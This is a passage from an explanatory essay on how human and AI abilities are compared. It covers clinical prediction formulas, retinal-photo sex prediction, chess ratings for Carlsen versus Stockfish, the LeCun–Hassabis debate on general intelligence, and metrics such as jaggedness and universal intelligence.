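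Comparisons that give judge and formula the same recorded facts may underrate experts who gather their own information, because they leave little room for "broken legs", the rare decisive facts that a formula omits. But evidence from interviews suggests that the chance to learn such facts does not give clinicians an advantage over formulas. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the information included interviews, even though interviews are a good place to learn about unusual circumstances. Presumably the interviews gave clinicians many more misleading impressions than decisive facts.

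Dawes suggested that people overvalue exceptions because they remember them so well. A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who did better. People notice when a formula misses something any doctor would have seen, but not when a doctor weighs the same test scores differently from one day to the next.

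Even the best formulas often predict poorly. A university dean complained to Dawes that the admissions formula's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.4 with outcomes, against 0.2 for the committee's, and that "twice nothing is nothing." Squaring these correlations shows that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in outcomes and the committee for 4%. Dawes replied that 16% was better than 4%, and that much of the rest was probably unpredictable luck. There may therefore be little room to improve on a formula, even one that is far from perfect.

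### A patient's sex from a photograph of the eye

People knew which facts mattered in admissions and diagnosis, but doctors looked at photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for decades without knowing that they contained predictive patterns. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks at Google on images from 284,335 patients. The networks learned to predict age, blood pressure and smoking, as well as sex, which eye doctors did not think a photograph could reveal.

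The model predicted sex with an area under the curve of 0.97. This means that, given photographs of a randomly chosen man and woman, it had a 97% chance of scoring the man's photograph as more likely to be a man's. Guessing would give 50%.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) repeated the result in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Doctors built the model with software that required no programming, using 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It scored 0.93 and classified 86.5% of new photographs from the same study correctly. On 252 photographs from an eye hospital, accuracy fell to 78.6%. There, the model was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease affecting the fovea, the small area responsible for sharp central vision. The hospital photographs are the more independent test, because Google's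 team had also used photographs from UK Biobank. The results show that the pattern also appears in photographs from elsewhere, but that the earlier score of 0.97 overstates how well such a model would do in an ordinary clinic.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tested 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance at telling men's retinas from women's, and no better than 31 people without medical expertise. To find out what the difference was, the team then studied which parts of the images influenced a neural network. They listed 14 possible differences between the sexes, tested them on two further sets of photographs, and confirmed five. In men, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic nerve was darker.

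After the ophthalmologists learned to look for these features, their performance improved greatly, so part of the original gap came from lack of practice. Doctors had no reason to acquire the skill, since they can find a patient's sex in the medical record, and even specialists had not picked it up from looking at thousands of retinas. Each difference is slight and overlaps between the sexes, so it shows up only when someone compares many correctly labeled photographs and tracks the averages. Networks do this during training, whereas people tend to notice features that are striking in a single image.

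### Weaknesses that people had not noticed

The systems that beat people at these tasks had little or no general ability. GPT-Neo-125M could continue a text but not hold a sensible conversation. Dawes's formulas only combined a short list of numbers, from 2 in the marriage study to 11 in the psychiatric one, and the retinal networks could only classify photographs. All of them were superior only at a narrow task, as a calculator is, although people had expected prediction and diagnosis to require more understanding than arithmetic.

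People also did not know that they were bad at these tasks. They know that long multiplication is hard because their answers can be checked and are often wrong. But readers get no score for the words they fail to predict, and admissions committees never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done. Eye doctors don't try to guess a patient's sex, so they never find out how badly they would do. Each weakness was discovered only when someone scored people's predictions and compared them with those of a machine or a formula. People probably have other such weaknesses in tasks that nobody has thought to score.

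## Chess and the dispute over whether human intelligence is general

Lack of practice may explain why people do badly at guessing the next token or a patient's sex from a retina, but it can't explain why the best chess players lose to computers. They have studied the game since childhood, and a free program on a laptop now beats them all. In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers disagreed in public about what such defeats mean. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, took them as evidence that human intelligence is specialised. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all.

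### How far ahead the programs are

Elo ratings rank chess players by their results against each other, and only the difference between two ratings has any meaning. If the opponent's rating is D points higher, a player's expected score per game is:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Equally rated players each expect 0.5 points per game, and a player rated 400 points lower than the opponent expects 1/11, or about 9 points from 100 games. Players gain rating points when they score more than the formula predicts and lose them when they score less. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists a program called Stash that scored 9.3% against opponents rated 392 points higher on average, compared with the 9.5% the formula predicts.

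Magnus Carlsen leads the human list for December 2026 with 2804 points, 12 ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). Computer Chess Index (2026) puts the program Stockfish 18 at 3553, 3627 or 3665, depending on how long it has to think. The middle figure is 823 points above Carlsen's, which gives:

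1 / (1 + 10^(823/400)) ≈ 0.009

Carlsen could therefore expect about 0.9 points from 100 games, or roughly two draws and 98 losses. His chances against Stockfish are like those of a strong amateur rated 1981 against him, since both gaps are 823 points. The newest version, Stockfish 19, gained up to 44 more points in tests by its developers.

This calculation treats the two ratings as being on the same scale, but they are only loosely linked, because Carlsen earned his against people and Stockfish earned its against other programs. Adding 200 points to every program's rating would leave predictions for games between programs unchanged but would greatly change the prediction for Carlsen. Banks gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess with shuffled starting positions. With 4093 in the formula, Carlsen would need about 1,700 games to expect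 a single point. The ratings support the conclusion that the best person would hardly ever take a point from the best program, but not an exact figure.

Another way to compare them is by how much time each side needs to play equally well. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core computer, would play as well as the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds to the champion's two hours. The estimate did not come from a match. Stockfish has since gained 244 points at the middle time limit, so it would presumably need even less time now.

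### Why chess is closer than multiplication

A thousandfold advantage in time is small compared with the gap in arithmetic, where a phone multiplies five-digit numbers about 5 billion times as fast as the best human calculator. Steve Newman examines this contrast in his essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, asking whether Stockfish beats Carlsen because computers are very good at chess or because people are bad at it.

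Newman answers that people are hopeless at multiplication but only moderately inefficient at chess. Like Moravec, he attributes the weakness at multiplication to evolution. Chess suits the brain better because positions contain strategic patterns, which people are reasonably good at judging. But the game is hard to predict, so even a player with excellent judgement gains from exploring thousands of lines of play, which people can't do.

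In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which had 480 custom chess chips, became the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match. It beat Garry Kasparov narrowly, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Newman adds that today's programs are dramatically better than people but still can't compress a lifetime's work into a second. The time-odds estimate is consistent with this, since at a thousandfold advantage a program would need about two weeks to do 40 years of a champion's thinking.

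A chess program tries its possible moves, then the replies to each, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function scores the positions it reaches, and the program works backwards from those scores, assuming that each side chooses its best move. With about 30 legal moves a turn, two moves by each side produce 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences, although good programs skip most of them. A program with a better evaluation function doesn't have to search as far ahead to play equally well.

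According to Newman, search and rigid rules were not enough for computers to outclass people, and programs began to win easily once neural networks gave them something like judgement. Stockfish's history only partly supports this. Version 11, the subject of the time-odds estimate, had no neural network, yet by its developers' estimate it already outclassed the champion. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that version 12 added a network and gained about 130 points. On the Computer Chess Index, the gain was 168 points at the shortest time limit but only 90 at the longest, as one would expect if good judgement partly makes up for a lack of search.

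Neural networks therefore widened a lead that programs already had. Before it used neural networks, Stockfish relied on a handwritten evaluation function, which its developers removed completely in 2024. The older versions resembled Dawes's formulas because people decided which features of a position mattered and the program combined them consistently.

### Whether people's best skills will be the last to fall

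Newman concluded that the better suited people are to a task, the longer AI will take to catch up. He saw AI making more and more tasks "look like chess", using speed and a vast memory for facts to make up for judgement that was no better than a person's. When he wrote, some tasks were still hard for AI to do this way. OpenAI's o3 model spent about $2,900 on each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning, while Newman could usually see the key idea in 5 to 10 seconds. He expected the cost to fall quickly. He was less sure about raising a child or running a company, which might need better judgement rather than just more speed.

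He doesn't think any task will stay beyond machines. On some tasks they might do little better than people, for example if experiments are so unpredictable that no intellect could plan research much better than people do. But he sees no evidence of this, since evolution didn't optimise people for research. Even where evolution did favour an ability, it had only living tissue to work with, so machines can still do better, as racing cars outrun cheetahs.

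The order in which machines overtook people at arithmetic and then chess fits Newman's rule. So does AI's recent success in research mathematics, another activity evolution did not prepare people for. Language fits less well, because children learn to talk without lessons, yet language models wrote fluently before they could reliably multiply four-digit numbers. Those models were trained on trillions of words of human text, and no comparable record exists of how people do housework. Newman also notes that tasks are easier to automate when performance is easy to measure. How well people are suited to a task is therefore only one influence on how soon AI catches up.

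The rule is also hard to use in forecasts. If the only evidence that people are well suited to a task is that machines still fail at it, no result could prove the rule wrong. It needs a separate measure of suitability, such as how close people come to the best possible performance, or how long their ancestors depended on the skill.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun goes further than Newman and rejects the idea of general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his remarks on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*. He said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". He said that "we suck" at chess, for example, because searching through possible moves takes more speed and memory than the brain has, while robots still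 can't do what any cat can.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but he called brains "extremely general" because in theory their architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. Hassabis granted that Carlsen may not play perfectly, but found it incredible what people can do with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

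### Counting the problems that people can't solve

LeCun attributes the illusion to people's inability to imagine the problems they would fail at. In an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, he supported this with a calculation and his thought experiment about rewiring the optic nerve. In the calculation, each of the nerve's million fibres is either on or off, and a simple visual task is a rule that gives a yes or no answer for every possible pattern.

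With n fibres there are 2ⁿ patterns. Each pattern can have either answer, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules. Two fibres allow 16 rules, three allow 256, and a million allow 2^(2^1,000,000). (LeCun gave the number of rules as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of patterns.) The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules, so LeCun calls people "ridiculously specialized".

The conclusion is true of people, but also of every finite machine. A device that stores B bits has at most 2^B possible states, so it can compute at most 2^B different rules. Zheng and Meister estimate that a brain could store 50 terabytes, or 4 × 10¹⁴ bits. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits, at 16 bits per parameter. Either would need 2^1,000,000 bits to be capable of computing every rule, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 2²⁶⁶.

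The count therefore can't show that people are narrower than AI. Taken literally, it would make the brain more general than Llama, but that also means little, because nearly all the possible rules are random lists of answers with no pattern to learn and no use to anyone.

The tests of word prediction and retinal photographs are better evidence that people overlook their own weaknesses. LeCun makes a similar point about gases, which people describe by pressure and temperature while treating the detailed motion of the molecules as heat. But people know they can't navigate by echoes as bats do, and they can evidently conceive of many other problems they fail at, including chess, LeCun's own example.

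### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

LeCun and three co-authors developed his position into a longer argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They distinguish two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving around and abstract thinking. They respond that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can train for almost any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They respond that training works well only for tasks close to those that mattered in human evolution.

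Carlsen is their main example because he shows how far human training in chess can go. They conclude that he is good only by human standards and "not objectively good at chess", since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

They are right that Carlsen is far from the best player, but "objectively" requires a standard that chess lacks. Anyone can measure how far a person falls short at multiplication because each problem has a correct answer, but nobody knows what perfect chess looks like or how close Carlsen or Stockfish comes to it. Their ratings only compare Carlsen with other people and Stockfish with other programs. A winning program also looks easy to write only in hindsight. As LeCun recalled on the podcast, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in the 1960s that a computer would be the best player within ten years, but it took about thirty.

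The larger gap in the argument is that chess ratings measure how well people do one task, while generality concerns how many kinds of task a system can do. Someone who is mediocre at a thousand different tasks has broad abilities, even if a specialised machine is better at each. To show that human intelligence is narrow, Goldfeder and colleagues would need to point to tasks that people can hardly learn at all. Echolocation, which they mention, is a better example than chess.

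### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that no system can be truly general, and for this they rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for a good option by checking one after another. Let f be a function that gives each option a value, and let y₁, …, yₘ be the values that an algorithm finds in its first m checks. For any two algorithms a and b:

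Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, a) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, b)

where each sum covers every possible function f. Averaged over all possible problems, then, every algorithm does equally well, including one that checks options at random. The theorem assumes that:

- the numbers of options and possible values are finite
- every possible function counts equally
- repeated checks of the same option don't count
- only the values found matter, not the computing time

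A simple example has three closed boxes, each of which may contain a prize, giving 2³ = 8 possible arrangements. If all eight are weighted equally, an empty box gives no clue about the others, so the order of opening makes no difference. Any method finds a prize in the first box it opens in four of the eight arrangements, and by the second box in six.

Now suppose that the left box always contains a prize, so only four arrangements occur. Someone who starts on the left always succeeds immediately. Someone who starts on the right succeeds immediately in two arrangements, but has to open a second box in another and all three in the last. Starting on the left therefore dominates starting on the right, because it is at least as good in all four arrangements and better in two. It would do worse only if the left box were empty, which never happens here.

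The theorem therefore leaves open whether a machine could outperform people at every task anyone cares about. It shows that learning requires assumptions about the world, as Goldfeder and colleagues say and Hassabis accepts. But real problems are far from a random sample of all possible functions. For example, nearby points in an image tend to have similar colours, and objects keep falling in the same direction. People and machines can both benefit from these regularities.

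Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so it will lose to one that concentrates on a few. This argument differs from the theorem, and it assumes that the tasks share nothing. But tasks can share a method. Long multiplication works for infinitely many pairs of numbers, so nobody has to learn each pair separately. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure and hurt when they compete for the same parameters.

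Their strongest evidence for specialisation is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress on the shapes of proteins because its designers concentrated on that one problem. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry could match it, unless the AI contained separate specialised parts. Many large models do send different inputs to different groups of parameters, but a user would still call such a system general.

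Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which used one learning algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, won a match against the specialised chess program Stockfish. By 2020, Stockfish was 150 points stronger than the version that lost. AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game, so only its learning method was broad. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that such methods succeed by exploiting structure that the tasks have in common. That is true, and this shared structure also explains how a single system could be good at many real tasks.

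### What a brain could learn with unlimited time

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that LeCun confused general with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, as the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it, is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, is the ability to adapt to any computable task with enough time and resources. Goldfeder and colleagues say people have neither. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, and argue that even if brains are, people's limited memory, time and attention restrict them to "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

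Time makes the biggest difference in chess. With enough paper and a book of rules, a patient person can carry out any program, including Stockfish, like the clerk in Turing's explanation of the digital computer. If the program examines a million positions a second, a plausible speed for a laptop, and the person needs a minute for each, then one second of the program's work would take the person almost two years without sleep. Carlsen could in principle match Stockfish's moves this way, but he would run out of time long before choosing the first one.

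Hassabis's argument therefore shows little about how well people perform under ordinary limits. It also doesn't distinguish brains from other hardware, because a cheap processor with enough added memory can carry out any computation too. Hassabis claims that a brain could learn the rules, but the clerk only follows rules that somebody else wrote. Following rules is easier than learning them, so the clerk's ability to do the first doesn't establish that a brain could do the second.

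The reply about a "tiny sliver" has the same weakness as LeCun's calculation. AI systems also have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a sliver of all possible problems. A limit that humans and AI systems share can't show which is more general.

### A replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a definition of the field's goal should be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that existing definitions of AGI don't meet these criteria. Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task that people can. Goldfeder and colleagues call this inconsistent, because a definition limited to human abilities isn't general. They also reject Morris and colleagues' combination of breadth and high performance, which they say is impossible with finite resources.

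Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks beyond human abilities. They measure progress by how quickly the system learns new skills. An SAI wouldn't need to have every skill at once. The distinction is useful because a model may have many skills but be slow to learn another. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that current systems still lacked the ability to learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

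The definition doesn't allow for ties in games such as tic-tac-toe, though that is easy to fix. Measuring progress is harder, because someone must decide which tasks to test and how much each matters. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise other definitions for requiring an ever-growing set of tests, but they don't define "useful" and must also choose tasks.

Learning speed is also ambiguous. A child learns a language from far fewer words than a language model needs, but the model takes less time.

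### Where the two sides disagree

LeCun and Hassabis agree on more than their exchange suggests, and part of what remains concerns only the word "general".

| Question | LeCun and co-authors | Hassabis | Do the claims conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a finite system specialise? | Yes | Yes, to some degree | No |
| Do people play chess perfectly? | No | No | No |
| Is human intelligence "general"? | No, it covers few of all possible problems | Yes, it could in theory learn anything computable | Mostly over the word |
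| Is the brain roughly a Turing machine? | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, but it matters little in practice |
| Can people master skills that evolution didn't prepare them for? | Often not to a high level | Yes, remarkably well | Partly |

Both answers in the third row could be true. A person may handle only a tiny share of all possible problems in a lifetime and still have a brain that could learn to solve any of them with unlimited time and memory. Neither answer settles how people compare with AI.

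Evidence can help to answer the question raised by the last row, although the two sides use different baselines. LeCun's example is one person playing chess unaided against the clock. Hassabis points to science and the Boeing 747, which large groups of people produced over generations with tools and written records. People can be poor at searching chess moves and still be very good at building institutions and machines that make up for such weaknesses. Results for individuals are mixed: practice makes people fast readers, but even the best mental calculators are far behind a phone.

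LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about the future of AI. LeCun called predictions of AGI within a year or two "complete delusion" and said that language models will never reach it, because the real world is too complicated to turn into tokens. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years. These timescales don't strictly contradict each other, but the two researchers expect different rates of progress.

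One of LeCun's technical objections to language models has weakened. Goldfeder and colleagues cite his argument that a model's chance of staying correct falls exponentially with each token it produces, like that of a person doing a long calculation. This holds if errors are independent and the model never corrects them. But the best models now multiply 20-digit numbers reliably, so either their error rate is tiny or they catch their mistakes. This is weaker evidence about the physical tasks LeCun has in mind when he compares robots with cats, because in arithmetic a model can check each step.

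## How many skills are combined into one comparison

Stockfish beats Magnus Carlsen at chess, but Carlsen can do thousands of things that Stockfish can't, so he is clearly better overall. A system that beats people at half the tasks on a long list is much harder to judge. The answer depends on which tasks are on the list and how someone combines the scores.

Suppose system A scores 90 out of 100 on one task and 10 on another, while system B scores 45 on both. A has the higher arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, at 50 to B's 45. B has the higher geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two scores, at 45 to A's 30. A's harmonic mean, 2 divided by the sum of 1/90 and 1/10, is only 18, while B's is 45.

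The three means differ in how far strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025) calls this compensability in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, and applied the three means to scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had given two OpenAI models for ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, vision and long-term memory.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
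|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 58% | 16% | 0% |

GPT-5 was more than halfway to the level of a well-educated adult by the arithmetic mean, but had made no progress by the harmonic mean. Its geometric mean was 16% only because Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas working. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero.

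Fourati prefers to average the results over a whole range of means, from harmonic to arithmetic, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. As support, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of visual reasoning. This evidence is weak, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. The system's intended use is a better guide to how to combine the scores. A zero for memory matters little if the user can keep notes for the model, but it is a severe handicap in a job that depends on remembering last week's work.

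### Scores in human standard deviations

Averaging also requires a common unit, since nobody can add marks for an essay to multiplications per second. A Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris, who also led the work on the 2023 grid of AGI levels, proposed one based on how much people differ from each other. For each task, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, calculate:

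z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of human scores. A z of +1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average, which is better than about 84% of people if human scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

They then clip each z at a limit C, for which they suggest 3. Anything above +3 counts as +3, and anything below −3 counts as −3. The mean of the clipped scores gives the model's overall level. Their standard deviation is the jaggedness index:

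J = √( (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

where N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the clipped score for task i and z̄ is the mean. The index runs from 0 to C. It is 0 for a model that is equally far above people at every task, and also for one that is equally far below them.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles.

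| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| z for AIME | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| z for ARC | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two z scores. The newer model is better on average and less jagged, mainly because it improved so much at the puzzles.

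Morris and colleagues point out that the example only illustrates the method. Two tests are weak evidence of a model's general ability. The human baselines also differ. The people who take AIME are already good at mathematics, so a score of +1.99 there is more impressive than the same score against ordinary adults would be.

Using human variation as the unit gives a large penalty to small failures at things that almost everyone does equally well. If nearly everyone recognises between 96% and 98% of familiar faces, with a standard deviation of 1 point, a machine that recognises 94% scores −3. On a test where people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the same 3-point deficit scores only −0.15. This method suits measuring how strange a machine's profile is better than measuring how useful the machine is.

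A system can be at human level on average and still be unlike a typical person at every task. For example, a system that is 2 standard deviations above the human average at half the tasks and 2 below it at the rest has a mean of 0 and a jaggedness index of 2.

### A calculator and a more balanced system

The table uses made-up z scores for a pocket calculator and a more balanced system to show why clipping matters. The calculator is at the upper limit for arithmetic and the lower limit for everything else.

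| Task | Calculator | Balanced system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | +3 | +1 |
| Summarising a report | −3 | +1 |
| Planning a journey | −3 | +1 |
| Holding a conversation | −3 | +1 |
| Counting objects in a picture | −3 | −0.5 |
| Mean | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| Jaggedness index | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The calculator's mean score is (3 − 12)/5 = −1.8, far below the average person's score of 0. Its arithmetic score is 4.8 above that mean and its other four scores are each 1.2 below, which gives J = √((4.8² + 4 × 1.2²)/5) = 2.4.

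Without clipping, the calculator would count as far superior overall, even though it can't read a sentence. Suppose arithmetic is scored by speed, the calculator is a trillion times as fast as the average person, and the human standard deviation is half the average. The calculator's z for arithmetic is then about 2 trillion. Even with a z of −3 on each of the other four tasks, its mean z is about 400 billion.

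This happens because speed has no upper limit, while most test scores can't fall far below the human average. A machine that solves nothing on ARC-AGI-1 gets z = −2.8, so failing ordinary tests, however many, can't offset a trillionfold advantage at a task with no maximum score.

The balanced system has general superiority over the average person but does not dominate, because the average person is better at counting objects.

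Clipping shares a drawback with percentiles, because it ignores how far a system is beyond the limit. The mean therefore can't distinguish a system that is somewhat better than almost everyone at every task from a superintelligence. The limit is also somewhat arbitrary, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th (2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1). The choice doesn't change the conclusion about the calculator, whose mean is −0.6C for any limit C.

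The choice of tasks affects the overall score, because dividing one kind of work into many entries gives it more weight, even when every entry counts equally. If the list contains multiplication, division, square roots, conversation and planning, the calculator scores +3 on the first three and −3 on the other two. Its mean is +0.6, so it counts as "better than people overall" even with clipping. Morris and colleagues discuss lists of ten to twenty cognitive abilities, lists of practical skills, and lists of what people actually use AI for. An American database of work has 232 activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills.

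### Averaging over every computable task

One way to avoid choosing tasks is to include all of them. In 2007, Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
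- π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess can be one, as can a page of sums with a reward for each correct answer.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
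- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

An infinite number of environments can't all have the same weight, so each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be wrong on an intelligence test. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that also guess the simpler pattern.

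Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, which give them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earned the full reward in the third environment and nothing in the other two would score 0.125. A generalist that earned half the reward in all three would score 0.4375.

The limit on rewards has the same effect as clipping. Since V can't exceed 1, no environment can add more than 2^(−K(μ)) to the total. If a test of multiplication took 100 bits to describe, perfect arithmetic would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, whether the machine was twice as fast as a person or a trillion times as fast.

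A person who slowly got every answer right would add just as much, unless the test rewarded speed. Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their measure. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their measure does reward agents that learn from little experience.

By this measure, Deep Blue scores very low, because it earns almost no reward outside chess and the measure gives little weight to environments as complex as chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. This fits the intuition that Deep Blue is narrow, but it places a program with hardly any practical use above one that beat the world chess champion. Nobody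 knows how people would score, but Legg and Hutter suggest that the score might not be very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from human senses.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value without ever reaching it. A practical test would have to sample environments and estimate their complexity.

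The weights are not neutral either, because the length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Changing the machine changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable choice of machine can bring any computable agent arbitrarily close to the highest possible score. On the same kind of measure, AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to achieve the maximum, can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

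Leike and Hutter's proof gives nearly all the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one chosen rule, but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it. With these weights, an agent that repeats a pointless routine scores very high, and one that tries anything else scores very low. The machines that produce these weights are contrived, but no one has found an agreed way to exclude them. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

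*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight. A preference for simple explanations does not show that simple environments matter more to anyone.

The measure has remained in use more as a guide to thinking than as a test. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use it to argue that intelligence is a continuum with no sharp thresholds, and say they don't mean it literally. They also consider restricting it to tasks of "current and future human interest". That would make it more relevant to people, but someone would again have to choose the tasks.

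### Measuring generality separately from capability

All of these totals mix how much a system can do with how evenly its abilities are spread. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure the two separately. They call an agent fully general if it can solve every kind of problem up to some level of difficulty, so an assistant that can do all simple tasks and no hard ones is fully general.

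In one paper's example, two agents both average 0.625 over six tasks. By the paper's definition, the second agent is more general because it consistently solves easy problems and fails on hard ones, while the first fails every problem in one subject, including the easy ones. Judged by task scores alone, the first would look more general, because it gets some marks on every task and the second completely fails two.

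Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that an agent solves. Then:

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread S = √( 2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ² )

generality = 1/S

Capability is the area under the curve of successes. Spread is zero when the agent solves every problem up to one level of difficulty and none beyond it, and it grows as the agent misses easy problems and solves hard ones. The difference between the two measures can be seen in an example with three imaginary agents that have the same capability on problems with difficulties from 0 to 10.

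| Problems solved | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All below 5, none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| None below 5, all above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

In one test, 48 people and 12 programs had to complete sequences of letters such as a, d, g, j. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but less generality than most of the people. They solved some difficult sequences built on such steps but failed easy ones that followed other patterns. On a set of simple learning tasks, however, the programs had about the same capability as the people and greater generality.

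The method also connects general superiority with dominance. If two agents are perfectly general, the more capable one can solve every problem that the other can, so a higher total is enough to show that it is at least as good everywhere. This does not hold for jagged systems, because a higher total does not show which problems such a system can solve.

However, whether more capable programs are also more general can depend on how difficulty is measured. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried two measures of difficulty with the same 419 programs in an iris classification task. More capable programs tended to be less general under one measure (a correlation of −0.32) and slightly more general under the other (0.11). Comparing people with AI is harder still, because the two find different things difficult. GPT-5.2's mistake at 127 × 82 is a failure at an easy problem by a human ranking of difficulty,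 but in a ranking based on what language models find hard, that problem might count as harder than writing code to simulate fluid flow.

### The case against any single scale

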